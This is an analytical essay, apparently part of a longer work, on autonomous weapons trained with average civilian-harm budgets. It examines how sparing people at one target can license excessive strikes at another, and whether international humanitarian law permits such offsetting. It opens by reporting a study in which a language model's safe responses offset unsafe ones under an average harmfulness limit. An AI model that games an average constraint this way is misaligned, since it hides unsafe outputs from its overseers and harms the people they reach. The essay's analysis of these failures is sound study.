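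The closest documented case comes from language models. Developers sometimes train a chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harmfulness score over many prompts at or below zero. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, found that safe responses can offset unsafe ones under such a limit, and called this "safety compensation". In their simplest example, one response scores −10 and another scores 5, so the average of −2.5 satisfies the limit even though the second response is unsafe. They also took a model whose average was already below zero while nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer, because the model already met the limit and training could focus on helpfulness.

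Deaths cannot be negative, but subtracting the budget from each engagement's deaths gives a harmless engagement a negative value, which can offset harm in another. With a limit of 2.5 per engagement, a harmless engagement counts as −2.5 and D counts as 5.5, so three harmless engagements more than offset one D.

Even within a single mission, a policy can offset harm against an outcome that might have happened but did not. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover in a cave with two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and crossing rocks damages the wheels at a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The limit on expected cost is 5, and the rover has a sensor that identifies the terrain correctly 80% of the time. If the sensor indicates rocks in tunnel A, the expected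 cost of entering is 8. If it indicates clear ground, the expected cost is 2. The two readings are equally likely, so a policy that enters tunnel A either way has an expected cost of 5, which meets the limit. This policy also has the highest reward, so the rover enters tunnel A even when the sensor indicates rocks and it could safely take tunnel B.

A weapon could do the same with a house that may or may not contain a family. Suppose its camera indicates that people are probably inside. The strike still fits the budget because, before the camera was used, there was an equal chance that it would show an empty house. That earlier chance does not justify the strike under the proportionality rule, because the information available before launch includes the camera's results.

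Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". They trace it to the form of the constraint rather than to any particular algorithm, and their example shows that policies without randomness can do it too. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reported a related problem with limits on how often, on average, a system takes certain actions in certain states. Under such limits, the best policy can violate Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule that the rest of an optimal plan must be optimal from whatever point the plan has reached. That policy can also be the only best one, so the designer cannot always avoid the problem by choosing another that does equally well. Limits that apply to each actual run do not have this problem.

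Chow and colleagues, however, argue that it is more natural to define safety over a whole sequence of events than for each state and action, citing work on robot motion, resource allocation and finance. They have a good case in those fields, because wear on a robot or losses in an investment fund accumulate for the same owner, who can reasonably accept a bad day in exchange for several good ones. But the people near D do not benefit when the people near B are kept safe.

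### Policies that keep track of the budget

How offsetting works in the field depends on whether the weapon keeps a record of the harm it has caused. If the designer freezes the policy after training and gives it no such record, the trade between engagements is complete before the weapon deploys. Precautions that the operators take at B and C do not change what the weapon does at D, which depends instead on whether the simulator included those precautions. Testers can therefore present the weapon with D before deployment and find out whether it strikes. However, the policy does not become stricter if the real engagements turn out more harmful than the simulated ones.

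Other policies take the remaining budget as an input. Tetteh and Fleming describe a version based on an earlier method, Sauté RL, which adds the fraction of the episode's budget still unspent to the state. This fraction, z, starts at 1 and changes at each step according to

$$z_{t+1}=z_t-\frac{c_t}{d}.$$

While z is below zero, a penalty replaces the reward, so the policy learns to avoid overspending.

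Suppose the patrol reaches D last, with a budget of 10. If A, B and C have killed six people, z is 0.4. Eight more deaths at D would take it to −0.4, which counts against striking. If precautions have prevented the deaths at B and C, z is 0.9 and the eight deaths at D fit within the budget. The earlier restraint is then directly responsible for the strike at D. Luck can have the same effect. If A, B and C were expected to kill six people but killed nobody, z is still 1 and the weapon has its full budget for D.

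This gets worse at the end of a patrol, because any budget left after the last engagement has no value. When only one target remains, it is optimal to make any strike that has a positive advantage and whose harm fits within the remaining budget, however small the advantage is relative to the harm.

In return, tracking makes the policy less likely to exceed a total on each patrol, while a frozen policy without a record may exceed it repeatedly. Tracking also makes the policy harder to test. A weapon that rejects D at a balance of 0.4 may accept it at 0.9, so testers would have to present D at many balances.

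A system could also replan after each observation. Ho and colleagues show that if the rover replans with the same limit of 5 after the sensor has indicated rocks, it chooses tunnel B, because the new plan no longer includes the reading that did not occur. But if a weapon replans each time with whatever remains of its budget, low harm in earlier engagements still allows more harm in later ones.

### When harm elsewhere blocks an acceptable strike

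The price can also rise enough to stop a strike that passes the separate test. Suppose the original four strikes are joined by a fifth, E, worth 35 points with 1 expected death. The policy carries out A, B, C and E, which together have 7 expected deaths, and uses the remaining 3 to carry out D three times out of eight. The price stays at 1.

Then families fleeing the fighting move in near E, and its expected deaths rise to 7. E still yields 5 points per death, so the policy keeps it. A, B and E now use the whole budget of 10, so the price rises to somewhere between 3 and 5 points per death, and the policy drops C, which yields only 3. C still passes the test of 2 points per death, because nobody near C has moved and its target is worth as much as before.

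Legally, this mistake is less serious than carrying out D. The proportionality rule does not oblige anyone to attack, so holding fire at C does not break it. Holding fire may still lead to harm, for example if C is a rocket launcher that later fires at a town. And although the people near C are safer as a result, this is because other people near E are in danger.

The designer could prevent both mistakes in these examples by fixing the price at 2 and dropping the budget. The weapon would then always make C and never make D. But nothing would limit total harm. With the families near E, the weapon would make A, B, C and E and cause 13 expected deaths. In general, a designer cannot both fix the price and limit total harm.

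## Does the law let restraint in one attack excuse excess in another?

Under a harm budget, sparing people near one target can lead to a strike on another. No article of Additional Protocol I expressly allows or forbids this trade. Lawyers derive the bar on offsetting from the proportionality rule, because that rule applies to each attack separately. The rule's wording strongly supports this reading, although the United States once took a looser view.

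### What the wording leaves out

Articles 51 and 57 of the Protocol state the rule in the singular, referring to "an attack" or "any attack". The duty to call off an attack also makes most sense for a particular attack. If the rule applied to the total harm over a month of fighting, a commander could not tell from it which attack to call off.

Restraint at strike B could excuse excessive harm at strike D only if it reduced the harm counted for D or added to D's military advantage. Gillard counts harm that would not happen but for the attack, which includes the eight deaths at D. Sparing people at B does not reduce that count, because their survival is not an effect of striking D. Nor is having harmed few people at B a military advantage that results from striking D.

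The International Law Association's *The Conduct of Hostilities and International Humanitarian Law* (2017) rejects a similar argument about the safety of soldiers. An air force might be able to bomb from a low altitude, which endangers its pilots, or from a high altitude, which protects them but kills more civilians. Most of the group that wrote the report accepted that preventing losses among one's own troops can be a military advantage. But the group agreed that a commander may not add the pilots' extra safety to the advantage of the high-altitude attack. That safety appears only by comparison with a low-altitude attack that nobody carried out, so it is not "concrete and direct". If it counted, the limit on one operation would depend on which alternatives the commander considered. Under a harm budget, the limit on D similarly depends on other engagements, some of which may exist only in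 a simulator. This is only an analogy, because the group was not discussing offsetting.

Offsetting also gives attackers credit for restraint that the law may already require. The duty to take feasible precautions applies to every attack, so if it was feasible to wait until the market near B had closed, the attacker had to wait. It would be odd if waiting also allowed the attacker to harm people at D. This argument does not cover every case, because an attacker may do more than the law requires, for example by giving up a lawful strike on a valuable target because one civilian might die. In that case, the wording of the rule prevents the restraint from counting at D.

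The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court, gave a more general reason in *The Prosecutor v. Zoran Kupreskic, Mirjan Kupreskic, Vlatko Kupreskic, Drago Josipovic* (2000), usually called the Kupreškić judgment. The case concerned an attack by Croat forces on Ahmići, a mainly Muslim village in Bosnia, in April 1993. The defence argued that similar attacks by Muslim forces on Croats somehow justified it. The judges replied that most of humanitarian law consists of absolute obligations that do not depend on the other side's behaviour, and that its rules exist primarily to benefit individuals, not states. They did not rule on offsetting, which relies on the attacker's own good conduct rather than the enemy's bad conduct. But if the rule exists to protect the individuals near D, it is hard to see how an attacker could satisfy it by sparing somebody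 else.

One might reply that the proportionality rule is a compromise, and so already allows some people to die for the sake of other goals. Sari emphasises this in recounting how states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s. Romania, Iraq, Egypt and others opposed including any proportionality rule, because it would in effect permit attacks that kill civilians. Other states found the draft too vague. A third group thought an absolute ban on incidental harm was unrealistic, since soldiers and civilians are often close together. The negotiators accepted the rule after making it subject to the precautions in Article 57. An ICRC representative defended it as a limited rule, but one that armies could observe.

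The rule is a compromise that accepts civilian deaths in exchange for military advantage, but it concerns how much harm an attack may cause for that attack's own advantage. Letting restraint in one attack offset excess harm in another would be a further compromise, and it would need its own basis in the text.

### Weighing harm against a campaign

The US Defense Department described a broader assessment in its 1992 report to Congress on the Gulf War. It wrote that proportionality prohibits military action whose negative effects clearly outweigh the military gain. Commanders could do this balancing target by target, as they often had during the war, or "in overall terms against campaign objectives".

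Together, the four strikes from the earlier example yield 39 points of advantage for 14 expected deaths, or about 2.8 points per death. If a commander applied the illustrative test of 2 points per death to the total, the strikes would pass, even though D alone yields only 1 point per death. The three better strikes would offset D even if the commander used no machine learning or harm budget.

In *Operation 'Cast Lead'* (2010), a study of proportionality with reference to an Israeli operation in Gaza, Wells-Greco wrote that the proportionality rule could apply to each bombing, to an integrated operation made up of several bombings, or to the whole war. Wells-Greco observed that attacking states generally prefer to apply it on a large scale, because attacks that cause less civilian harm can then balance attacks that cause more. Assessing harm cumulatively could even let an attacker justify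 deaths now by pointing to lives saved later in the campaign. Wells-Greco warned that this would effectively deprive civilians of the protection of Article 57. States might want to offset harm in this way, but their preference does not make it lawful.

The International Law Association's study group thought the Defense Department's sentence seemed to confuse two bodies of law. One governs when a state may use force at all. A state acting in self-defence must keep its force proportionate to the attack against it and to the aim of stopping that attack, so proportionality under this law is judged over the whole operation. The other governs how the parties fight once a war has begun, and includes the rule on incidental harm. The group argued that an "attack" under this rule must be a finite operation with defined limits and certainly cannot mean the whole conflict, since the overall goals of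 a war are hardly a "concrete and direct" advantage.

There is also a practical reason to keep war aims out of the assessment of each attack. The Protocol's preamble, which Sari cites, requires the parties to apply the Protocol's rules regardless of the causes they are fighting for. If war aims counted, a state fighting for its survival could accept more civilian deaths when attacking the same bridge than a state fighting over a strip of border land. Many governments at war say that their survival is at stake, and civilians would have less protection from any government that believed it.

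The 1992 statement still carries some weight, because customary law develops from what states do and what they regard as law, and the United States has fought many wars since 1977. But it was one sentence in a report to Congress, and it is ambiguous. The department did not write that a good overall balance could make an attack lawful if it would be unlawful on its own. It may have meant the campaign assessment as an additional check. According to Gillard, the department's later manual refers instead to the advantage of an attack as a whole, which is narrower than the objectives of a campaign.

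In 2000, a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the ICTY's prosecutor listed several unresolved questions about proportionality, including what to count when adding up harm and advantage, and "the standard of measurement in time or space". The committee suggested that the answers might have to come case by case. So the bar on trading harm between attacks is firm when the attacks are clearly separate, and less firm when it is unclear whether several strikes are one attack.

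### Can lawful attacks add up to an unlawful campaign?

Adding attacks together could also count against the attacker. In the Kupreškić judgment, the ICTY judges considered repeated attacks on military targets that each cause incidental harm, where all or most of the attacks fall in a grey area, raising doubts without plainly breaking the rules. The judges suggested that the cumulative effect might be unlawful, because such a pattern may endanger civilians excessively. They offered this as an example of how to use the Martens clause, a provision from 1899 that appeals to principles of humanity where treaties give no specific answer. The case was about the persecution and killing of villagers, so the passage is better read as a general remark than as the basis for the convictions.

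The committee that reviewed the NATO bombing called the passage "progressive" but found its practical meaning ambiguous. In its view, a series of lawful attacks does not become a crime merely because there are many of them. It understood the judges to mean that civilian victims should be assessed overall against the campaign's goals. At a conference in Geneva that June, Antonio Cassese, who had presided over the trial, strongly rejected the committee's interpretation.

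Gillard also finds little, if any, support for the cumulative approach. She considers it counter-intuitive that individually lawful attacks could become unlawful when added together. She thinks repeated high incidental harm may instead raise the question of whether the attacker took the precautions required by Article 57. That would at least give investigators something definite to examine, such as whether the attacker kept using large bombs after seeing the damage they did to nearby homes.

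A simple calculation supports her objection. Let $a_i$ be the advantage of attack i and $h_i$ its expected harm, and suppose that the law allowed at most k deaths per point of advantage. If advantages and harms simply add up, then

$$h_i \le k\,a_i \;\text{ for every } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sum_i h_i \le k\sum_i a_i.$$

If every attack passes the test, the total must pass too, but the total can pass even when one attack fails. With k = 0.5, the four strikes pass together but D fails by itself. So applying the same test to the total instead of to each attack can only loosen the rule. The total could fail while each attack passed only if the standard for totals were stricter, or if the attacker had counted the same advantage more than once, for example by crediting each of two bombings with the full value of cutting the same supply route.

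But the Kupreškić judges were concerned with attacks whose lawfulness was in doubt, and such doubts can accumulate. Suppose that ten attacks each independently have a 70% chance of being lawful. The chance that all ten are lawful is then less than 3%, so a court could be almost certain that the attacker had broken the rule at least once without knowing in which attack. The committee was discussing attacks "deemed to have been lawful", where no such doubt remains. The two positions are therefore more compatible than they first appear, though neither supports using a good record to excuse an unlawful attack.

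The committee's own review shows the difference between a campaign average and the assessment of a single attack. The committee noted that NATO aircraft had flown 10,484 strike sorties and that about 500 civilians had died, or roughly one for every 21 sorties. It concluded that these figures did not indicate a campaign aimed at causing substantial civilian casualties. But the deaths were unevenly distributed. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group whose figures the committee used, had documented 90 incidents in which civilians died, and 12 of them accounted for 62% to 66% of the deaths.

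The committee also examined the most problematic incidents separately, including the bombing of a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge on 12 April 1999. A passenger train was crossing the bridge when the first bomb hit. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, but the train had slid forward and this bomb hit it too. At least ten people died. The committee found that the bridge was a legitimate target and that nobody had deliberately targeted the train. It considered the two bombs separately. Its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless in releasing the second, but they agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate. They based this on what the crew could see and how long they had to react, and did not offset the deaths on the train against the thousands of sorties that had killed nobody.

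### A second limit, on the war as a whole

Lubell and Cohen (2020), in *Strategic Proportionality*, accept that the existing rule applies only to specific attacks. They think this leaves a gap, because every attack may be proportionate while the total number of civilian deaths becomes intolerable. The law on self-defence does not reliably fill this gap. Many lawyers apply it mainly to the decision to start fighting, and it is unclear how far it covers wars between states and armed groups, which are now the most common kind. Their example is Israel's operations in Gaza. Critics pointed to the number of civilians killed, while Israel maintained that it did not have to assess the total as long as it could justify each operation.

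Lubell and Cohen propose that the overall harm expected from a conflict must not outweigh its legitimate strategic aims. This principle would bind all parties in every kind of armed conflict, throughout the fighting. Political leaders and the high command would be responsible for it, because a soldier or field commander cannot assess the harm of a whole war. Leaders would have to review the balance regularly, and also when they authorised weapons that greatly changed the potential for harm or approved new targeting policies. Lubell and Cohen have nuclear weapons and cluster munitions in mind, but a decision to send out a large fleet of autonomous weapons with a common harm budget could plausibly require a review too.

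The principle is not clearly law yet. Lubell and Cohen present it as "at least" *lex ferenda*, law as it ought to become. They argue that states already behave as if total harm matters, since they sometimes end wars without winning them, as the United States did in Vietnam and Israel did in Lebanon. This is fairly weak evidence of a legal duty, because both states were also losing soldiers and a government may stop fighting when a war becomes too costly or unpopular. Lubell and Cohen also cite official statements that condemn force as "disproportionate" without tying the word to either existing body of law. They concede that the harder part of their case is showing that states regard the principle as binding.

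The proposal would add a second limit and leave the first in place. Lubell and Cohen insist that it should not weaken or replace the rule for individual attacks. Strategic aims might justify extending a war to a new area, for example, but each attack there would still have to pass the narrower test. In the notation above, and with H as the most harm that the strategic aims could justify, an attacker would have to meet two conditions:

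$$h_i \le k\,a_i \;\text{ for every } i, \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i h_i \le H.$$

With k = 0.5, strike D fails the condition on the left however large H is. Strikes A, B and C pass it, and together they cause 6 expected deaths. If H were 5, the attacker would have to give up one of them even though each was lawful by itself. Neither strategic aims nor military advantage can be measured exactly in practice, but the structure of the conditions still matters. A harm budget resembles the condition on the right, and training a weapon with that condition alone makes offsetting possible.

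A government that rejects offsets and requires every attack to be proportionate could still adopt a policy stricter than the law by also limiting total civilian deaths across a campaign.

### Who is responsible if someone sets only an average?

Article 57 binds those who plan or decide upon an attack, but with an autonomous weapon the relevant choices may be years apart. A designer chooses the harm budget and the training scenarios, and a commander later decides where to send the weapon. The budget may determine whether the weapon strikes at D, even though the designer may not know that D exists.

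Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, argues that the user of the weapon always carries out the attack, even if the weapon strikes something the user did not intend. In her view, programmers generally cannot be responsible for war crimes if the system fails, because they usually work in peacetime and their work has no link to a particular conflict. She notes that Marta Bo disagrees, arguing that programmers retain some control over a weapon after a user activates it because they help decide how it complies with the law. They could therefore be responsible if they could foresee the risk of a crime.

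Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether using it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A reviewer who checked only the average harm would miss the possibility of a disproportionate strike at D. Gaeta also considers it unquestionable that the actions of autonomous weapons used by a state's armed forces count as acts of that state, including actions the user did not intend. The state could therefore be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no individual had committed a crime.

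Individual guilt is harder to establish. Under the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, it is a war crime in international armed conflicts to intentionally launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive harm. (The Statute compares the harm with the "overall" advantage, but that word matters more to the question of what counts as one attack.) The Protocol's rule requires neither knowledge nor a clear excess. Gillard warns against reading these requirements into the rule, and the International Law Association's study group agrees that the Statute's wording does not change it.

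The difference matters for a commander who knows only an average. The Protocol's rule applies the standard of a reasonable commander, who would probably want to know what the weapon does near homes and markets before using it there. A commander who never asked could therefore break the rule without knowing that any strike would be excessive.

The crime requires actual knowledge, which the Rome Statute defines as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur "in the ordinary course of events". The Elements of Crimes, which helps the court's judges interpret the Statute, adds that for this crime the perpetrator must have judged that the harm would be clearly excessive. Someone who sets only an average makes no such judgement about any attack. An average of 0.1 expected deaths per engagement over 600 engagements might come from 60 strikes on important targets that each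 kill one person, or from a handful of strikes like D, so the average cannot by itself show that anyone knew of clearly excessive harm.

Test results could change this. Suppose they show that the weapon makes a clearly excessive strike in one engagement out of 200, and the commander still sends it on patrols with 600 engagements. The commander should expect three such strikes, and if the engagements are independent, the chance of at least one is about 95%. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew that clearly excessive attacks would occur in the ordinary course of events. The defence could reply that the Statute requires knowledge about the attack that the accused launched, and that the chance of clearly excessive harm in each engagement was only 0.5%. The wording favours the defence if each engagement is a separate attack. If activating the weapon launches a single attack that covers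 all the patrols, the prosecutor's argument is stronger, although the court would then compare the harm with the advantage of the whole operation.

More specific information would make a commander's knowledge easier to prove. If testers told the commander that the weapon always strikes in situations like D, and the commander sent it where one was almost certain to arise, the defence could no longer rely on the low chance for each engagement. Gaeta notes a concern among scholars that users may lack the required state of mind because they cannot foresee everything a learning system will do. Reporting only an average would make this problem worse, because commanders would not learn even of the dangers that testers had found.

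## When do several strikes count as one attack?

The law bars offsetting between attacks, but within a single attack the attacker weighs all the expected harm against all the anticipated advantage. If strikes B and D from the earlier example were parts of one attack, sparing people at B could therefore help make D lawful. The best legal defense of a harm budget is thus to argue that the strikes it covers form a single attack.

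### The attack as a whole

Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which could describe a single bomb. But several states declared when ratifying the Protocol that they would assess proportionality using the military advantage from the attack as a whole, not only from isolated parts of it. Gillard's Chatham House study lists ten states that made almost identical declarations: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain and the United Kingdom. The United States and Israel have made similar statements.

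The idea behind the declarations is reasonable. Bombing one of two bridges over a river gains little if the enemy can use the other. A commander who valued each bombing as if the other would not happen would find each nearly worthless, even if destroying both bridges would trap an army.

It is less clear how much counts as the whole. The International Law Association's study group notes that none of these states has officially explained the phrase. Some commentators conclude that an attacker may judge each attack's value by its place in the plan for the entire campaign, but the study group limits the whole to a finite operation, which at least excludes the entire war.

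At least one tribunal has taken a wider view. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission considered an air strike on a power plant at Hirgigo that was meant to supply a major port and naval base. Most of its members held that an attack's advantage must be considered in relation to the whole armed conflict, and that hardly any advantage could be more evident than effective pressure to end a conflict. The study group rejects this view because it would allow the advantage to be purely political. The commission was deciding whether the plant was a legitimate target, not whether the harm was excessive. But if the same reasoning applied to proportionality, an attacker could claim that almost any strike helped to end the war.

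### The word "overall" in the Rome Statute

The Rome Statute uses a similar phrase in its war crime of causing excessive harm, which compares the harm with the "concrete and direct overall military advantage anticipated". The Protocol's rule does not include the word "overall". A footnote in the Elements of Crimes adds that the advantage may or may not be related to the target in time or place.

The footnote came out of very controversial discussions, and the study group sees a risk that it will encourage unjustifiably broad interpretations. The footnote's supporters had the fairly narrow purpose of covering attacks planned to produce an advantage later and somewhere else, such as the feigned attacks that helped Allied forces land in Normandy in 1944.

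The ICRC told the Rome conference in July 1998 that "overall" was redundant and did not change the law, because the Protocol's wording already allowed for an attack on one target to bring an advantage that lasts a long time or appears far away. On this reading, "overall" is of little use for offsetting, because the advantage of striking D may appear next month or in another province but still has to come from striking D.

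### When one strike depends on another

Gillard proposes assessing the proportionality of an attack on its own if its advantage neither depends on other acts nor is affected by them. If the attack is part of a larger operation in which other acts contribute to the advantage, Gillard proposes assessing the whole operation, even if those other acts are not themselves attacks.

Gillard's first example is a group of anti-aircraft sites. Destroying one may achieve little if the others can still shoot down aircraft in the area, so a commander should assess the strikes on all of them together. Her second example is Operation Fortitude, in which the Allies carried out diversionary attacks in the Pas de Calais to draw attention away from Normandy. A raid near Calais gained little by itself, because the Allies were not going to land there, but it was valuable because it made the real landing easier.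 Gillard writes that if this happened today, the raid would be assessed in relation to the Normandy landing.

The test fits the requirement that the advantage be "direct", which, according to a commentary cited by the study group, means that no further condition or agency intervenes. Destroying one anti-aircraft site makes the sky safe only if the other sites are out of action too. If the attack includes all the sites, meeting that condition is part of the attack.

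However, Gillard accepts that partial dependence is enough for strikes to count as one attack, and in a war nearly everything depends partly on something else. A raid on a fuel depot is worth more if the enemy is also short of trucks, and still more if an offensive is about to start. Someone who counted every such link could treat most of a campaign as one attack. The study group's insistence on a finite operation rules out the extreme case but does not settle where one attack ends and another begins.

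Gillard cites in support an older, slightly more helpful definition by the legal scholars Bothe, Partsch and Solf. They define an attack as coordinated violence by a specific military formation in a specific operation, though a lone sniper or a single bomber can also carry one out. Fortitude and the landing fit this definition less well than the anti-aircraft sites do, because the invasion involved many formations.

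Gillard considers it essential to use the same boundary for harm and for advantage, wherever it lies. Suppose ten diversionary raids, each expected to kill 50 civilians, support a landing worth 400 points. Under the illustrative test of 2 points per death, each raid needs 100 points, so it would pass if planners weighed the landing's full value against that raid's deaths alone. All ten raids could pass this way, although together they would be expected to kill 500 civilians and would need 1,000 points, even before counting anyone killed in the landing itself.

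Grouping strikes does not relax the other rules. Each part of a larger attack may still be an attack in its own right, so each must be directed at a military objective. The duty to take feasible precautions should also apply to each part. An attacker who could easily have used a smaller warhead at one site cannot excuse the larger one by showing that the total harm was acceptable.

### Counting the attacks of an autonomous weapon

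A person who activates an autonomous weapon may set off many strikes without choosing any of them individually. Kwik (2024), in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack*, argues that lawyers have paid too little attention to how many attacks these strikes amount to. Lawyers often say that a human commander must make the legal assessment for each attack. If every shot is an attack, that requirement rules out autonomous weapons, because a person would have to assess every shot. But if each activation is an attack, a single assessment could cover everything the weapon does until it stops.

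In an example from the Asser Institute (2024), where Kwik is a researcher, a commander activates a weapon against a tank platoon at noon, and it fires 7 shots at 4 tanks. At three o'clock, the commander uses it against 4 tanks guarding a city's main routes, and it fires 6 shots.

| What counts as one attack | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
| Each shot | 13 |
| Each target | 8 |
| Kwik's middle position | 5 |
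| Each activation | 2 |

Another option is to group all shots against targets that share a characteristic, or "signature". If being an enemy tank counts as a signature, all 13 shots could be one attack.

Kwik rejects both extremes. He groups engagements by how close they are in time and space, and how close they need to be depends on the context. The institute doesn't explain its total of 5. It probably counted the strikes on the platoon's tanks as one attack because those tanks were close together, and each strike on the other four tanks as a separate attack because they stood on different routes.

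Counting more strikes as one attack allows more offsetting. Suppose one of the tanks guarding the routes is beside a block of flats, and striking it would probably kill six people. On Kwik's count, the value of destroying that tank alone would have to justify the six deaths. If each activation is an attack, the value of destroying the three other tanks guarding the routes also counts towards justifying the deaths. If all enemy tanks share a signature, so does the value of destroying the platoon three hours earlier.

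Kwik's criterion and Gillard's can give different answers. The diversion near Calais depended on the landing in Normandy, although the two places are far apart. Conversely, tanks in a platoon may be only metres apart even if destroying each one is useful whatever happens to the rest. The criteria may differ partly because they serve different purposes. Gillard groups attacks only to assess proportionality, while Kwik's unit also affects how often a commander has to verify targets or consider cancelling an attack. The same strikes could therefore count as five attacks for verification but fewer for proportionality, for instance if troops could enter the city only after all four guarding tanks were gone.

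The two criteria agree most easily when a person has chosen a compact group of targets. CNAS (2021), a US think tank, describes existing weapons in which a carrier releases guided submunitions above a concentrated group of targets that a human operator has selected. Each submunition then picks a target from the group. The strikes are close in time and space, and they probably have a common purpose. The engagements of a patrol that searches a province for a week are much less connected.

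### Judging strikes before the targets are known

The ICRC requires every possible strike to be lawful, so a commander who treats each activation as one attack still cannot compare only the expected totals. One foreseeable excessive strike breaks this requirement, even if the weapon will rarely make that strike. Users must also account for relevant changes they can reasonably foresee between activation and impact. The ICRC thinks this is feasible only if users strictly limit the weapon and its surroundings so that few outcomes are possible.

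The ICRC's requirement does not settle what counts as one attack. A strike on a linked set of targets could arguably comply because the set as a whole does. But the commander would then have to assess every possible combination of strikes, including those where the weapon strikes only some of its targets. With ten targets, each of which the weapon may or may not strike, there are 1,024 combinations. Most would need little thought, but a few could involve heavy civilian harm for almost no military gain.

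Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, disagrees with the ICRC about when users can complete the assessment. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and identifying the particular person or object. If an operator tells a weapon to look for enemy vehicles of a certain type, nobody knows at that point which vehicle it will find. Sari concludes that the duty continues until the weapon has identified the actual target, so the operator cannot fully meet it when activating the weapon.

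The proportionality rule applies only to attacks on military objectives, so verification has to come first. If the operator cannot finish verifying a target when activating the weapon, they cannot finish assessing the proportionality of striking it either. Sari's argument raises the difficult question of who, or what, completes the assessment once the weapon is searching by itself. The ICRC holds that a machine may never do so.

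The ICRC and Sari disagree, but both positions make it hard to defend an average as the legal assessment. For the ICRC, the average omits the individual strikes that the commander must check in advance. For Sari, it comes too early, before any person or machine has identified the targets. Neither position rules out grouping strikes. An operator who sends a weapon against specific targets chosen in advance can and must verify them before launch, and could then assess linked strikes together.

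### Why a shared budget does not make one attack

Under a harm budget, what the weapon does at D depends on what happens at B. Gillard's test concerns whether the military advantage of one strike depends on another, and a budget does not create that dependence.

Let a(S) be the advantage of making a set of strikes S. The advantages of two strikes are independent if

$$a(\{i,j\}) = a(\{i\}) + a(\{j\}).$$

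In the earlier example, B is worth 12 points and D is worth 8, and striking both is worth 20. Precautions at B can change how often the weapon strikes D, but D is still worth 8 points. The budget limits total harm but doesn't change any strike's advantage.

Judging each strike separately at a shared price also assumes that each strike's advantage is independent of the others. When that assumption holds, Gillard's test treats the strikes as separate attacks. If the strikes depend on each other, grouping them is easier to justify, but a weapon that scores each one in isolation may choose badly.

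A defender of the budget could reply that all the strikes during a patrol serve a common mission, which is sometimes a good reply. Suppose forty trucks supply an enemy battalion. Losing one makes no difference, but losing thirty-five would stop the battalion from fighting. A commander could reasonably assess those strikes together, because they contribute to an advantage that none could achieve alone. That reason depends on the battalion's need for supplies and would apply equally if the weapon had no harm budget. The strikes of a patrol that attacks whatever military objects it comes across are not linked in this way, even if each one helps to weaken the enemy.

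Dependence can also count against the attacker. Suppose a missile battery needs both its radar and its command vehicle, so destroying either would disable it. Disabling the battery is worth 10 points, and each strike is expected to kill 4 people. Separately, each strike passes the test of 2 points per death, because 10 points is more than the 8 required. Assessed together, they fail, because the 8 expected deaths require 16 points and the two strikes still gain only 10. Separate assessments would count the same 10 points twice.

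Article 57(3) also addresses this case more directly. It requires an attacker who can choose between military objectives offering a similar advantage to choose the one whose attack is expected to endanger civilians least. A reward function that gave 10 points for each vehicle would instead encourage the weapon to destroy both.

### A swarm attacking one air-defence network

The case for grouping is much stronger for a swarm of drones sent against a single air-defence network. Suppose three anti-aircraft sites cover a corridor that bombers need to fly through. Destroying all three would open the corridor, which is worth 30 points. Destroying only one or two would leave it closed and be worth 1 point per site for the lost equipment.

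| Strike | Advantage (points) | Expected deaths | Points needed at 2 per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Site 2 alone | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Site 3 alone | 1 | 7 | 14 |
| All three sites | 30 | 10 | 20 |

All three strikes would fail if the commander assessed each as though the others would not happen, but they pass when assessed together. This closely resembles Gillard's own example. If a person has chosen the three sites and the drones strike within minutes of each other, Kwik's emphasis on time also supports treating the strikes as one attack, though his emphasis on space may not if the sites are many kilometres apart.

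Offsetting can be lawful here. Suppose the expected deaths at sites 1 and 2 were originally four and six. With the seven at site 3, the total would be 17, which would require 34 points, so the attack would be unacceptable. Precautions that reduced the deaths at the first two sites to one and two would make the whole attack acceptable, including the deaths at site 3. Restraint at two targets would have allowed harm at a third, much as it does under a harm budget. But the corridor cannot open unless site 3 is destroyed, so the seven deaths there are part of the harm done to open it. The eight deaths at D, by contrast, add nothing to the value of striking B.

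The attacker must not use the group to hide unrelated strikes. Suppose the swarm also makes strike D on its way to the network. The total becomes 38 points for 18 deaths, which passes because the test requires only 36. But D does not help to open the corridor, and its target is worth the same whether or not the corridor opens. D is therefore a separate attack under Gillard's test, and it fails because it has only 8 of the 16 points it needs.

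An advantage that depends on several strikes is also easily lost, so a commander should count the expected advantage rather than the full 30 points. If each strike has a 90% chance of destroying its site, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all three is about 73%. Including the small value of destroying one or two, the expected advantage is about 22 points, still enough to justify 10 deaths under the test. If each strike has only an 80% chance, the expected advantage falls to about 16 points and the attack fails the test, assuming that a strike endangers the people nearby whether or not it destroys its site.

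The assessment may also change during the attack. If site 1 survives and the swarm has no drones left to strike it again, the corridor will stay closed. Destroying site 3 would then gain 1 point and cause seven expected deaths. The duty to call off an attack that turns out to be excessive would require stopping the remaining drones, if someone still can. A weapon with a limit of ten deaths in total might carry on, because it would still be within that limit.

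Even if a designer defined an episode as one attack on one network, the constraint would limit only the average harm across all the networks in the simulator. A swarm could cause excessive harm at a network inside a city because its attacks on desert networks harmed nobody, even though no military advantage connects those attacks.

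## What numbers have armed forces and experts put on acceptable harm?

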